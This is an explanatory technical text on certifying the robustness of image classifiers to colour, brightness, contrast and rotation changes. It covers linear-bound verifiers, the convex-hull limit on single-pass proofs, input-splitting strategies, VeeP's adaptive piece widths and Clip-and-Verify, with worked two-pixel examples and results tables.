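In the two-pixel example, fixing the slope α of the lower line at either 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the margin for brightness offsets from 0 to 0.4, although the true margin never drops below 0.05.

The verifier can split the range at b = 0.2. On the lower half, the ReLU's input is never positive, so the ReLU equals zero and the margin is 0.25 − b, which is at least 0.05. On the upper half, the input is never negative, so the ReLU equals b − 0.2 and the margin is b − 0.15, which is also at least 0.05. The verifier makes no error on either half, so the choice of slope no longer matters.

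An optimised slope does equally well here without splitting the range, since α = 0.5 gives 0.05 over the whole range. This works because the margin is a convex function of b, with a single bend that turns upwards. A lower bound on such a function uses only the lower lines, whose slopes the program can choose. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that if one layer of ReLUs represents a convex function of one variable by adding an upward bend at each corner, the tightest method that treats each neuron separately gives exact bounds.

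The way a function is written can also determine whether fixed slopes succeed. The two-pixel margin can be written as 0.05 + ReLU(0.2 − b) + ReLU(b − 0.2), and in that form, bounding each ReLU below with a slope of 0 proves that the margin is at least 0.05. But a trained classifier's weights are already set, and they weren't chosen to make verification easier.

Downward bends are harder because, when a ReLU enters the margin with a negative weight, the verifier has to use the upper line, which joins two fixed endpoints and can't be adjusted. For example, if we extend the brightness range to b = 1, the second pixel reaches its limit of 1 at b = 0.4 and the first at b = 0.6, so the clip adds two corners. The lowest margin is still 0.05.

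The clip on the first pixel subtracts ReLU(b − 0.6), whose upper line over this range is 0.4b. If γ is the slope of the lower line for the second pixel's clip, the bound becomes

margin ≥ 0.25 − b + γ(b − 0.4) + 2α(0.6b − 0.2).

At b = 0 the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.4α − 0.4γ, and at b = 1 it is −0.75 + 0.8α + 0.6γ. The best choice is α = 5/6 and γ = 0, which makes both about −0.083, so no choice of slopes proves the property over the whole range. Splitting the range once, at b = 0.6, does prove it. Above the split the image is always (1, 1), with a margin of 0.65, and below it α = 0.5 and γ = 0 give 0.05.

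A CIFAR-10 classifier with a colour layer has thousands of bends, upward and downward, spread over several layers. The best slopes reduce the error from these bends but rarely remove it. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* points out that each gradient step in the search for slopes needs a full backward pass, so twenty steps take about as much computation as running twenty pieces with fixed slopes. Splitting and slope search work well together. *Fast and Complete* reported speed-ups of up to five times over earlier verifiers from using gradient-tightened bounds inside branch and bound.

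### A single pass also certifies mixtures of images

The second obstacle comes from a theorem by Mohapatra and colleagues. If a verifier certifies a set S of images in a single pass, using the same enclosing lines for every image, that pass also certifies every image in the convex hull of S. The convex hull is the set of all pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of images in S.

To see why, take two images y and z from S and a mixture x of them.

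1. Each neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of pixels. Its input at x therefore lies between its inputs at y and at z. Both of those lie in the interval from l to u that the verifier computed for this neuron, so the input at x does too.
2. The verifier's two lines enclose the ReLU everywhere between l and u, so they are valid at x as well.
3. For a neuron in the next layer, the verifier combines these lines into a linear function L of the pixels that never exceeds the neuron's input. It then sets l no higher than the smallest value of L on S. Because L is linear, L(x) lies between L(y) and L(z), so it is at least l, and the neuron's input at x is at least L(x). The same argument works for u. The input at x is again inside the interval, so this neuron's lines are valid at x, and the argument repeats layer by layer.
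4. The final bound is a linear function that never exceeds the margin and is positive on all of S. Its value at x lies between its values at y and z, so it is positive, and the margin at x is positive too.

The same steps work for mixtures of more than two images and with a transformation layer in front. With such a layer, the verifier rewrites L in terms of the parameter before minimizing L, but this can only lower l.

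For example, rotating the hue of pure red, (1, 0, 0), by half a turn gives cyan, (0, 1, 1), and the average of the two is a medium grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The same rotation turns the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), and the average is the same grey. In general, half a turn replaces each colour value v with 2l − v, where l is now the pixel's lightness, so averaging any photograph with its half-turned version gives a greyscale picture.

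One pass over the full hue circle would therefore have to certify that greyscale picture, which no hue shift can produce unless the photograph was already grey. One pass over shifts from −1.5 to 1.5 would have to certify it too, because the two ends of that range are half a turn apart. If a classifier gets every hue-shifted photograph right but the grey one wrong, no single pass over either range can succeed, whichever slopes the program chooses.

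Splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces brings the mixtures closer to images that the transformation can produce. If a piece covers 0.2 units of hue, the average of its two end images differs from one of those images by at most 0.05 in any colour value, because each pixel's colour path turns at most one corner over that range. Mohapatra and colleagues use rotation to illustrate how mixtures can differ from the transformed images, with two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8.

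For brightness and contrast, the theorem makes no difference until a pixel is clipped, because a mixture of brightened images is also a brightened image. Clipping can bend the path, but the mixtures may still be harmless. In the two-pixel example with b from 0 to 1, the images follow a path from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 1) and then to (1, 1), and the mixtures fill the triangle between those points. The margin is at least 0.05 throughout the triangle, yet the single pass failed. A one-pass proof therefore needs a safe convex hull, but can fail even when the hull is safe.

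#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the verifier derives each neuron's interval from linear functions of the pixels and bounds its activation with lines that hold over the whole interval. CROWN and its version with optimised slopes both work this way. ExactLine instead treats each linear piece of the network separately, so it can prove stability along a curved path without proving anything about mixtures. Any program that runs several separate passes can do the same.

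More elaborate bounds don't remove the limit. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) studied methods that enclose all the neurons in a layer jointly, which is more precise than enclosing each one between two lines. Suppose the first part of a network turns an input range into a set of images and the second part classifies them. They proved that the lower bound from any such layer-by-layer method is no higher than the classifier's true minimum over the convex hull of those images. They checked their proofs in the Lean proof assistant.

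Methods that enclose several layers together can sometimes reduce the error. But for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues constructed networks on which enclosing that fraction together still leaves an arbitrarily large error.

They also proved that splitting restores exact bounds for their strongest layer-by-layer method if every piece of the input range still forms a convex set after each layer. With one parameter, each piece must stay on a straight line throughout the network, which ExactLine achieves by cutting at every bend. A verifier can usually stop splitting much earlier, because it only has to show that the margin is positive.

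### Explicit splitting

Explicit splitting means running the verifier separately on every piece. It is valid because the minimum over a range equals the smallest of the minima over its pieces:

min over I₁ ∪ I₂ of the margin = min(minimum over I₁, minimum over I₂).

If the verifier proves a positive lower bound on the margin over each piece, the margin is positive over the whole range. The pieces must leave no gaps, so neighbouring pieces share an endpoint.

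On a narrower piece of the parameter range, more ReLUs have inputs that don't change sign. The verifier represents these ReLUs exactly, and the lines around the others fit more closely. If we cut the two-pixel range into five equal pieces, only the middle one contains the bend, and the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that splitting the input makes it easy to recompute tighter intervals at every layer. Tighter intervals in the early layers also tighten those in later ones. Splitting on the sign of one neuron may not tighten the intervals in the layers before it.

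More pieces don't always give a better result. With fixed slopes, splitting the range into two equal pieces proves the two-pixel property, but splitting it into three does not. The two-piece split works so well because it cuts the range exactly at the bend, b = 0.2. With three pieces, the middle one runs from about 0.133 to 0.267, and its bound is about −0.017. Splitting the range into five equal pieces works, with a bound of 0.01 in the middle piece. A real network has bends at thousands of different settings, so the pieces have to be both narrow and well placed.

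A single unproved piece prevents a certificate for the whole range. In one experiment, *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) rotated handwritten digits by up to 40° in either direction and split this range into 200 pieces. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces but certified the full range for only 15% of the images. If the unproved pieces lie far from zero, the verifier can still certify a shorter range around the original image.

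The running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, because the verifier repeats the whole calculation for each. For colour changes, Mohapatra and colleagues found that a few pieces were enough. The example command in their code uses hue pieces 0.2 units wide, so certifying the range from −1 to 1 would take ten runs.

The total computation is still proportional to the number of pieces, but the waiting time need not be, because many pieces can be processed in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on one graphics processor. Image classifiers need more memory than the control examples in that tutorial. If a program stores one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of 32-bit numbers for each piece, 40,000 pieces need about 670 GB, so the program would have to process them in batches.

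Neighbouring pieces produce similar calculations, and some programs are designed to reuse them. The method in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* first proves that every point in a box of values at some middle layer leads to the right answer. It then computes each piece only up to that layer. If the result fits inside the box, that piece needs no further calculation. On rotations of up to 2° combined with contrast changes of 10% and brightness changes of 1%, this made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast.

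The gain from reusing proofs depends heavily on the network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse mainly on changes to a few pixels. With fixed reuse settings, verification ran about twice as fast for one network trained for provable robustness, but about 10% slower for several ordinary networks. This is because a box large enough to cover many pieces must include every neuron whose sign is undecided in any of them, and a box with too many undecided neurons cannot be proved safe.

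### Implicit splitting

For highly nonlinear changes, Mohapatra and colleagues developed implicit splitting, which requires less computation. It also divides the range into pieces, but it builds only one set of linear bounds for the classifier and uses it for every piece.

1. Divide the parameter range into S pieces and bound the transformation separately on each. These bounds are tight because the transformation is nearly straight over a short piece.
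2. For every neuron in the classifier's first layer, compute the range of its input on each piece.
3. Merge the S ranges into one interval per neuron, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound.
4. Draw one pair of lines for each neuron over its merged interval.
5. Use these lines to express the inputs of the next layer as linear bounds in the pixels. Evaluate those bounds on each piece, merge the results, and continue to the last layer.

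The program saves computation in the fifth step. For two neighbouring layers of 2,048 neurons, folding the lines into the weights takes a matrix product with about 8.6 billion multiplications, and the program does this once instead of S times. Evaluating the finished bounds takes about 6 million multiplications for each image and a few times that for a piece, so even a hundred pieces add fewer multiplications than one such product.

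Splitting the range tightens the bound on the red value in a hue shift. For hues from 0.5 to 2.5, one pass gave a lower bound of −0.125 on the table entry for red, which never drops below 0. Splitting at 1.5 gives lower bounds of 0.5 on the first piece and 0 on the second, so the merged range starts at the correct value of 0. The input range for the classifier's first layer then no longer includes red values that cannot occur.

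Implicit splitting does not help in the two-pixel example with b from 0 to 0.4, because the transformation was already exact and all the error was in the classifier. Cutting at b = 0.2 gives the neuron input ranges of −0.2 to 0 and 0 to 0.2, which merge back into the original interval. Das and colleagues note that shared proofs can have this problem when a neuron is on in some pieces and off in others, although they never saw this in their experiments.

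The convex-hull theorem also applies to implicit splitting, because all the pieces share the same lines. More implicit pieces can describe the transformation better, but the pass still has to certify every mixture of images from the whole range. Past some point, the only way to tighten the proof further is to use several explicit pieces and split each one implicitly.

#### Rotation

Rotation was the main reason for inventing the method. As a picture turns, one original pixel influences a given position in the new picture only within a very small range of angles, where its influence rises and then falls. Two lines enclose this curve poorly, even over 2°. Mohapatra and colleagues judged explicit splitting alone infeasible because it needed about 40,000 pieces to get good results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

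The rotation experiments used explicit pieces 0.5° wide, each divided into 100 implicit pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of up to 2,048 neurons, a single pass without splitting certified an average rotation of 0.006°. Ten implicit pieces alone raised this to 0.033°, and combining explicit and implicit pieces raised it to 14.81°, still less than half the attack bound of 37.53°. On traffic signs the corresponding figures were 0.041°, 0.206° and 31.53°, with an attack bound of 33.43°.

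They also varied both kinds of splitting on one network for handwritten digits. The table gives the average certified rotation for ten images, rounded to whole degrees, with one column for each width of explicit piece.

| Implicit pieces in each explicit piece | 0.3° wide | 0.5° wide | 1° wide | 1.5° wide | 2° wide | 3° wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
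| 10 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Even before rounding, every average was within a degree of a multiple of ten. The example command in the code searches rotations up to 100°, and with ten images, one image certified to 100° would add exactly 10 to the average. Each step from 40 to 50 therefore probably comes from a single image.

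The result depends mostly on the width of an implicit piece, which is the explicit width divided by the number of implicit pieces. The average is about 50 when that width is below about 0.07°, about 40 between 0.075° and 0.15°, and about 30 at 0.2°. Only the last column departs from this pattern, where implicit pieces of 0.2° certify almost nothing and pieces of 0.15° reach only 30.

Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that extra implicit pieces stop helping because of the convex-hull theorem, and the drop in the 3° column fits that explanation. The results for narrower explicit pieces level off near 50° for a simpler reason. A certified range cannot extend past an angle at which an attack succeeds, and the average attack bound for this network was 49.76° on their larger set of 200 images.

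### Results for colour

Colour changes follow much straighter paths than rotation, so Mohapatra and colleagues used explicit splitting alone. The results come from the same 2019 experiment as the one-pass figures given earlier. Hue is again in units of 60 degrees.

| Change and network | One pass | After splitting | Attack bound | Share of attack bound certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 | 67% |
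| Hue, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 | 91% |
| Hue, traffic signs | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 | 97% |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 | 92% |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 | 96% |
| Saturation, traffic signs | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 | 98% |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 | 93% |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 | 90% |
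| Lightness, traffic signs | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 91% |

On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, splitting raised the certified hue shift from 24 to 108 degrees, with an attack bound of 118 degrees. A range that extends 108 degrees in both directions includes shifts half a turn apart, so a single pass over it would also have had to certify the greyscale picture. Splitting the range into separate passes removed that requirement.

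According to the paper's introduction, the improvement from splitting is 100–300%. The improvements in the table vary more widely, from 14% for saturation on traffic signs, where one pass had already certified most of the range, to about 420% for lightness on the 6 × 2048 network.

Some of the remaining gaps may come mostly from coarse steps rather than loose bounds. The search for failures used a grid about as coarse as the pieces. If the hue experiments used pieces of 0.2 units, as the example command does, the nearest failure could be up to 0.2 units closer than the attack bound. The certificate also has to stop at the edge of the last proved piece. The gaps of 0.17 units on the convolutional network and 0.08 on traffic signs are within that margin. The gap of 0.48 on the 6 × 2048 network is too large for coarse steps alone to explain, so narrower pieces or better bounds would probably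 have certified more. A smaller network with five layers instead of six did somewhat better, at 1.119 units out of 1.449.

For brightness combined with contrast, Mohapatra and colleagues published only a chart. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen reported figures for this combination in 2022, as well as results for single changes on much larger networks. Their system, VeeP, also places a colour layer before the network, splits the parameter range explicitly and runs a verifier on each piece, but it chooses each piece's width using the results from earlier pieces. The table gives averages over 50 images. The CIFAR-10 classifier has about 311,000 neurons and the ImageNet one about 444,000.

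| Change | Network | Attack bound | Share certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10 | 3.36 | 99% | 27.5 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 98% | 5.6 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 100% | 10.8 |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 100% | 7.9 |
| Brightness and contrast | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 each | 96% | 73.4 |
| Hue | ImageNet | 0.99 | 78% | 40.6 |
| Saturation | ImageNet | 0.39 | 97% | 27.7 |
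| Lightness | ImageNet | 0.16 | 93% | 64.8 |
| Brightness | ImageNet | 0.22 | 95% | 68.8 |

These ranges run in only one direction from zero, so a hue range of 3.36 covers about 202 degrees. A certificate of 1.794 in both directions covers slightly more, at 215 degrees. The 2022 task was harder in other respects, because the classifier was about thirty times the size of the 6 × 2048 network and the proof covered every wrong class instead of one chosen at random.

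Verifying two parameters together takes much more computation than verifying one. Brightness alone took about 8 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor. Brightness with contrast took 73 minutes on eight, or roughly 75 times as much processor time, even though the target range for brightness was smaller. The number of pieces grows faster with two parameters because halving the width of the pieces in both directions produces four times as many, rather than twice as many.

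## Choosing where to split and how large each piece should be

A proof is valid if the pieces cover the parameter range and the verifier succeeds on all of them, but the choice of pieces can change the running time tenfold. The verifier often fails on wide pieces, and each failed attempt takes time. It usually succeeds on very narrow pieces, but many more are needed to cover the range. The simplest methods cut the range into equal pieces or keep halving any piece that fails. VeeP, the 2022 system by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, predicts a good width for each piece from the results so far.

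### Equal pieces and halving

With a transformation layer and an optimised slope, the two-pixel example needs no splitting, so we use a weaker verifier here. It encloses the images from each piece in a pixel box and finds the lowest margin in the box. If a piece runs from b = s to b = e, the worst image in its box combines the darkest first pixel, 0.4 + s, with the brightest second pixel, 0.6 + e. The lowest margin is therefore

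0.25 − e + 2·ReLU(s − 0.2).

The table gives the lowest margin over all the boxes when we cut the range from 0 to 0.4 into equal pieces.

| Number of equal pieces | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin in any box | −0.017 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.017 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.028 |

The proof of stability works with five pieces but not with six, although the six are narrower. An even number of pieces puts an edge at b = 0.2, which is the worst place for one. The ReLU does not help the proof on a piece that starts there, so that piece has to end before 0.25. By comparison, a piece that starts at 0 can extend almost to 0.25, and one that starts at 0.24 can extend almost to 0.33. With nine or more pieces, each is narrower than 0.05, and the proof works wherever the edges fall.

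In the previous section, b = 0.2 was the best place to cut, because linear bounds are exact on either side of the bend. The best places to cut therefore depend on the verifier as well as the network, and nobody can determine them in advance. Equal splitting also makes every piece as narrow as the most difficult part of the range requires.

Halving, the simplest form of branch and bound, avoids the guess by starting with the whole range and cutting every failed piece in half. In the example, this takes nine verifier runs, four of which fail.

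| Piece | Lowest margin in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | −0.15 | fails |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.05 | proved |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.15 | fails |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.05 | fails |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.05 | proved |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 | fails |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.05 | proved |
| 0.2 to 0.225 | 0.025 | proved |
| 0.225 to 0.25 | 0.05 | proved |

Someone who knew the best widths could finish in three runs, with the pieces [0, 0.24], [0.24, 0.32] and [0.32, 0.4]. Two runs cannot be enough, because the first piece must end before 0.25, and a piece that starts below 0.25 must end before 0.35.

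Halving replaces each piece that fails with two smaller ones, so a finished proof has one more success than failures, and almost half the runs prove nothing. The final pieces can also be as little as half as wide as they could be, since a piece that is slightly too wide gets cut in half. If the provable width changes slowly along the range, these two effects together can require up to about four times as many runs as the best choice of pieces.

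Halving also needs a way to detect real failures. No sound verifier can prove a piece that contains a failure, so on the faulty variant of the example, halving would continue forever around b = 0.2. Running the classifier at the midpoint of each unproved piece finds the failure in this example, because the first midpoint is b = 0.2, where the margin is −0.01.

### Predicting the next piece

VeeP proves a piece that starts at zero, then one that starts where the first ended, and so on. Before each verifier run, it estimates how long a piece of width δ would take and whether the proof would succeed.

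Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen define the proof velocity as the width proved divided by the time taken, or zero if the attempt fails. On small networks the time hardly depends on the width, so a piece twice as wide gives twice the velocity. On large networks the verifier does more refinement work as the piece gets wider, and they found that the time grows roughly exponentially. This gives

V(δ) = αδ·exp(−βδ),

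where α and β are constants to estimate (this α is not the slope of a ReLU's lower line). The derivative is α(1 − βδ)·exp(−βδ), so the velocity peaks at δ = 1/β. Beyond that width, making the piece wider adds more time than it is worth. If β is zero there is no peak, and the widest provable piece is best.

The second quantity, which they call sensitivity, is the verifier's lower bound on the margin over the piece. At width zero it is the exact margin of a single image. As the piece widens, more ReLUs have inputs of undecided sign and the bound falls faster. For a small network with two inputs, which they varied over a square of side δ, the bound was 2.8 up to δ = 1, where one neuron became undecided. It was then 3.8 − δ up to δ = 2, where a second neuron became undecided, and 6.2 − 2.2δ after that. In a large network these bends are so close together that the bound looks like a smooth curve,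 which they approximate by

S(δ) = α′ + β′·exp(γδ).

Both formulas come from measurements on several networks with three verifiers, and no theorem guarantees either.

The curve for S has three unknown constants, so VeeP needs at least three points on it. One run of the classifier gives the first point, which is the exact margin at the start of the new piece. VeeP estimates the other two by taking the bounds from the last two attempts and shifting them by the difference between the old and new starting margins. This assumes that the bound will fall with width as it did in those attempts. The velocities of the same two attempts determine the two constants in V.

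Here is one prediction with made-up numbers. The next piece starts at an image whose margin is 1.0.

| | Earlier piece, width 0.01 | Earlier piece, width 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at its start | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Lower bound over the piece | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Same drop from a margin of 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Time taken | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |

The curve for S must pass through 1.0 at width 0, 0.9 at 0.01 and 0.7 at 0.02. The second drop is twice the first, so the curve is S(δ) = 1.1 − 0.1·2^(100δ), which reaches zero at a width of about 0.035. The time grows by a factor of 1.5 for each extra 0.01, so β is about 40.5 and the velocity peaks at 1/β, or about 0.025. The bound is still positive there, so VeeP would choose that width. A piece of 0.035 might just be provable, but it would take about 27 seconds instead of 18 and cover less of the range per second.

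If the second attempt had taken 12 seconds, the peak would be at about 0.055, where the predicted bound is far below zero. VeeP would then choose a piece just under 0.035 wide, the widest with a positive predicted bound.

VeeP corrects each predicted width before using it. If a narrower piece failed during the last few attempts, VeeP reduces the new width to the last failed width or the last proved one, whichever is smaller. It then subtracts a small constant and, if the result is below the minimum width of 0.00001, uses the minimum instead. The run ends when VeeP has covered the target range or when a piece of minimum width fails. In the second case, VeeP assumes that a real failure lies just beyond. A bad prediction wastes time but can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier still has to prove every piece.

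One run in the paper tests a classifier called AlexNetTiny on an ImageNet photograph with brightness offsets from 0 to 0.2. VeeP started with no earlier results, so it used preset widths of 0.0001 and 0.001 for the first two pieces, and the verifier proved both. The third piece started at 0.0011, where the margin was 1.52. VeeP used this margin and the first two results to predict a width of 0.0028, and the verifier proved that piece too. The three pieces together cover 0.0039, which is about one step on the 0-to-255 scale and 2% of the target range. If every later piece were 0.0028 wide, VeeP would need 71 more.

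### Brightness and contrast together

With two parameters, VeeP covers a rectangle with squares. It lays the first row along the brightness axis, then adds rows above it until it has covered the contrast range. In a run on a handwritten digit with a target of 0.08 for both parameters, the first square was 0.018 wide, so the second row began at a contrast of 0.018.

The squares in a row differ in size, so the top of the proved region is uneven. VeeP tracks the region's corners and reports only a full rectangle. At one stage of this run, it had proved every combination of brightness up to 0.08 and contrast up to 0.065. VeeP also bases its predictions on the nearest earlier square, which may be in the row below and be a better guide than the last square it tried.

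Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen chose squares because predicting a separate width for each parameter would be more complex. But covering the range with squares can take more pieces than necessary. If the verifier could handle pieces three times as wide in contrast as in brightness, it would need about three times as many squares as rectangles.

Whatever the shape of the pieces, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Covering a range of 0.08 with pieces of width 0.018 takes five pieces for one parameter, 25 for two and 125 for three. In Das and colleagues' experiments on combined rotation, contrast and brightness, cutting each range into four gave 64 pieces per image, and cutting each into ten gave 1,000. For VeeP, the worst-case number of proved pieces is the target range divided by the minimum width, raised to the number of parameters. For a range of 0.3, this is 30,000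 with one parameter and 900 million with two. Real runs need far fewer, but better prediction cannot remove the exponential growth.

### What prediction saves

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP with halving and with equal pieces, using the same verifier (GPUPoly) and colour layers for all three. In a separate calculation for each image, they found the widest provable piece at several places in the range and used the smallest of these widths for the equal pieces.

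The experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) used a fully connected network with 50,000 neurons and a convolutional network with 88,000. Those on clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) used a fully connected network, also with 50,000 neurons. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments used the ResNetTiny and AlexNetTiny classifiers from the previous section. The server had eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Most runs used one GPU for up to 90 minutes, but the runs that varied brightness and contrast together on CIFAR-10 used all eight for up to three hours.

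Each entry in the table gives the share of the attack bound certified, then the minutes taken, averaged over 50 images.

| Network and change | VeeP | Halving | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, brightness | 100%, 0.5 | 100%, 1.2 | 98%, 4.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional, brightness and contrast | 99%, 26.1 | 98%, 35.2 | 81%, 77.3 |
| MNIST, fully connected, brightness | 100%, 1.9 | 100%, 11.5 | 100%, 13.4 |
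| MNIST, fully connected, brightness and contrast | 94%, 54.5 | 59%, 86.4 | 62%, 81.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, brightness | 100%, 3.5 | 100%, 15.5 | 100%, 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 100%, 7.9 | 100%, 32.1 | 89%, 60.6 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 96%, 73.4 | 49%, 144.6 | 30%, 164.1 |
| CIFAR-10, hue | 99%, 27.5 | 62%, 59.1 | 77%, 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 98%, 5.6 | 100%, 21.0 | 96%, 68.8 |
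| CIFAR-10, lightness | 100%, 10.8 | 100%, 45.9 | 76%, 32.6 |
| ImageNet, brightness | 95%, 68.8 | 59%, 87.6 | 59%, 82.7 |
| ImageNet, hue | 78%, 40.6 | 25%, 67.4 | 37%, 68.1 |
| ImageNet, saturation | 97%, 27.7 | 79%, 69.0 | 71%, 74.9 |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93%, 64.8 | 17%, 83.4 | 52%, 71.4 |

VeeP was the fastest in every row. On the easier problems, halving certified the same range but took longer, and for saturation on CIFAR-10 it certified a slightly larger range than VeeP. The large differences in certified range were on the problems where the other methods ran out of time.

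VeeP's weakest result is hue on AlexNetTiny, where it certified 78% of the attack bound. The average time of 40.6 minutes was well under the 90-minute limit, but some images may have reached it. In other cases, the verifier may have failed even on a piece of minimum width. The grid search may also have missed a closer failure.

The evaluation also covered two larger classifiers, with ten images each and up to three hours per image on all eight processors. On ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 network with 558,000 neurons, VeeP and halving both certified 98% of the attack bound for saturation, but VeeP took 45 minutes and halving took 123. On the full-size AlexNet, VeeP certified 92% of the bound for brightness and 93% for lightness, while halving certified 6% and 3% and used the full three hours on every image.

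In one experiment, all the methods ran to completion on brightness and saturation for ResNetTiny and AlexNetTiny, so that speed could be measured separately from the time limit. Halving took 4.4 times as long as VeeP, and splitting into equal pieces took 10.2 times as long, though the paper's conclusion describes these as "up to" figures. Another experiment simulated an ideal left-to-right method, which finds the fastest next piece by grid search, without counting the search time. VeeP took 1.2 times as long as this ideal, so better predictions could save little more time with the same verifier.

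Halving therefore took about five times as long as the ideal method, although it needed only four times as many runs. This difference is plausible because halving's failed runs are on the widest pieces, which are the slowest to check.

The choice of target favoured VeeP because every range ended at the attack bound, where the classifier gives a wrong answer, so halving's first attempt was certain to fail. For a modest range well inside the attack bound, halving may succeed at the first or second attempt. Halving can also send many pieces to a graphics processor at once, while VeeP has to wait for each result before it can choose the next width. On a small classifier, running pieces in parallel could save more time than halving's extra runs take.

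### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Most current verifiers split on neurons instead of inputs, treating a ReLU's negative and positive cases separately. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* explains that they avoid input splitting because the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes it infeasible for images.

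The same paper (2025) also changes the order in which the verifier processes its subproblems. The order matters most when a counterexample exists, since a proof has to cover every subproblem anyway.

With a transformation layer, the network has only one or two inputs, so the objection to input splitting no longer applies. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that neuron splitting also has an exponential worst case, because N ReLUs have up to 2^N combinations of signs. A good choice of neuron can rule out many combinations at once, so much recent research concerns how to choose the neuron.

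When brightness is the only parameter, the two kinds of split are closely related. In the two-pixel example, treating the neuron's negative and positive cases separately is the same as cutting the range at b = 0.2. But a neuron deep in a real network may switch on and off several times as the picture gets brighter, so one of its cases can cover several separate intervals. Sotoudeh and Thakur's piece counts showed that few of the 2^N combinations occur along a line.

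With two parameters, the verifier must choose which one to split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two common rules. The first is to split the parameter with the widest interval. The second is to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, typically from the weights in the current linear bound, and choose the one that would improve it most. Suppose that bound is 0.05 − 0.9b − 0.2c, with brightness b from 0 to 0.1 and contrast c from 0 to 0.3. Contrast has the wider interval, but brightness can lower the bound by 0.09 and contrast by only 0.06, so the second rule selects brightness.

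The widest-interval rule also depends on each parameter's units. A hue range of 0.3 units is 18 degrees, and a program that measured hue in degrees would nearly always split hue before brightness. Rescaling every parameter to run from 0 to 1 avoids this.

### Keeping what a failed attempt proved

When an attempt to verify a piece fails, halving the piece discards the linear bound from that attempt, even though the bound may be positive, and so prove the property, over much of the piece. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound to cut away the proved part, so that the next attempt covers only what is left. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

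In the two-pixel example with a transformation layer and a slope of 0, the bound over the whole range is 0.25 − b. Its minimum is −0.15, so the first run fails. But the bound is positive for every b below 0.25, so only the interval from 0.25 to 0.4 still has to be verified. The neuron is always on there and the margin is exactly b − 0.15, so a second run proves that the margin is at least 0.1, whereas halving the range would take three runs in total.

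With several parameters p1, p2 and so on, the bound has the form a1p1 + a2p2 + … + k, and the unproved points are those where it is zero or less. The region they form may have a slanted edge, so the verifier replaces it with the smallest box that contains it. To find the new limit for one parameter pi, let qj be the smallest value that ajpj takes in the box, for each of the other parameters. An unproved point must then satisfy

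aipi ≤ −k − (the sum of the qj for all the other parameters).

Dividing by a_i gives a new upper limit for p_i if a_i is positive and a new lower limit if a_i is negative. If a_i is zero, the limits of p_i don't change. The verifier keeps the new limit only if it is tighter than the old one. If a parameter's lower limit ends up above its upper limit, no unproved points remain. The calculation takes a few additions and one division per parameter.

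We can apply this to the two-pixel image with b from 0 to 0.2 and c from 0 to 0.1. With a slope of 0, the bound is 0.25 − b − 0.6c, with a minimum of −0.01. The bound leaves unproved only the points where b + 0.6c is at least 0.25. Since 0.6c is at most 0.06, b must be at least 0.19 at these points. Since b is at most 0.2, c must be at least 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083. The remaining box has less than 1% of the original area. Inside it, the neuron is always on and the margin is at least 0.056, so the proof is complete after two runs.

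If the verifier used a slope of 1 for neurons whose input range extends further above zero than below, and a slope of 0 for the rest, halving the longer side each time would take seven runs, three of which would fail. With an optimised slope, the verifier would prove this small rectangle in one run, but in a large network even the best slopes leave many pieces unproved.

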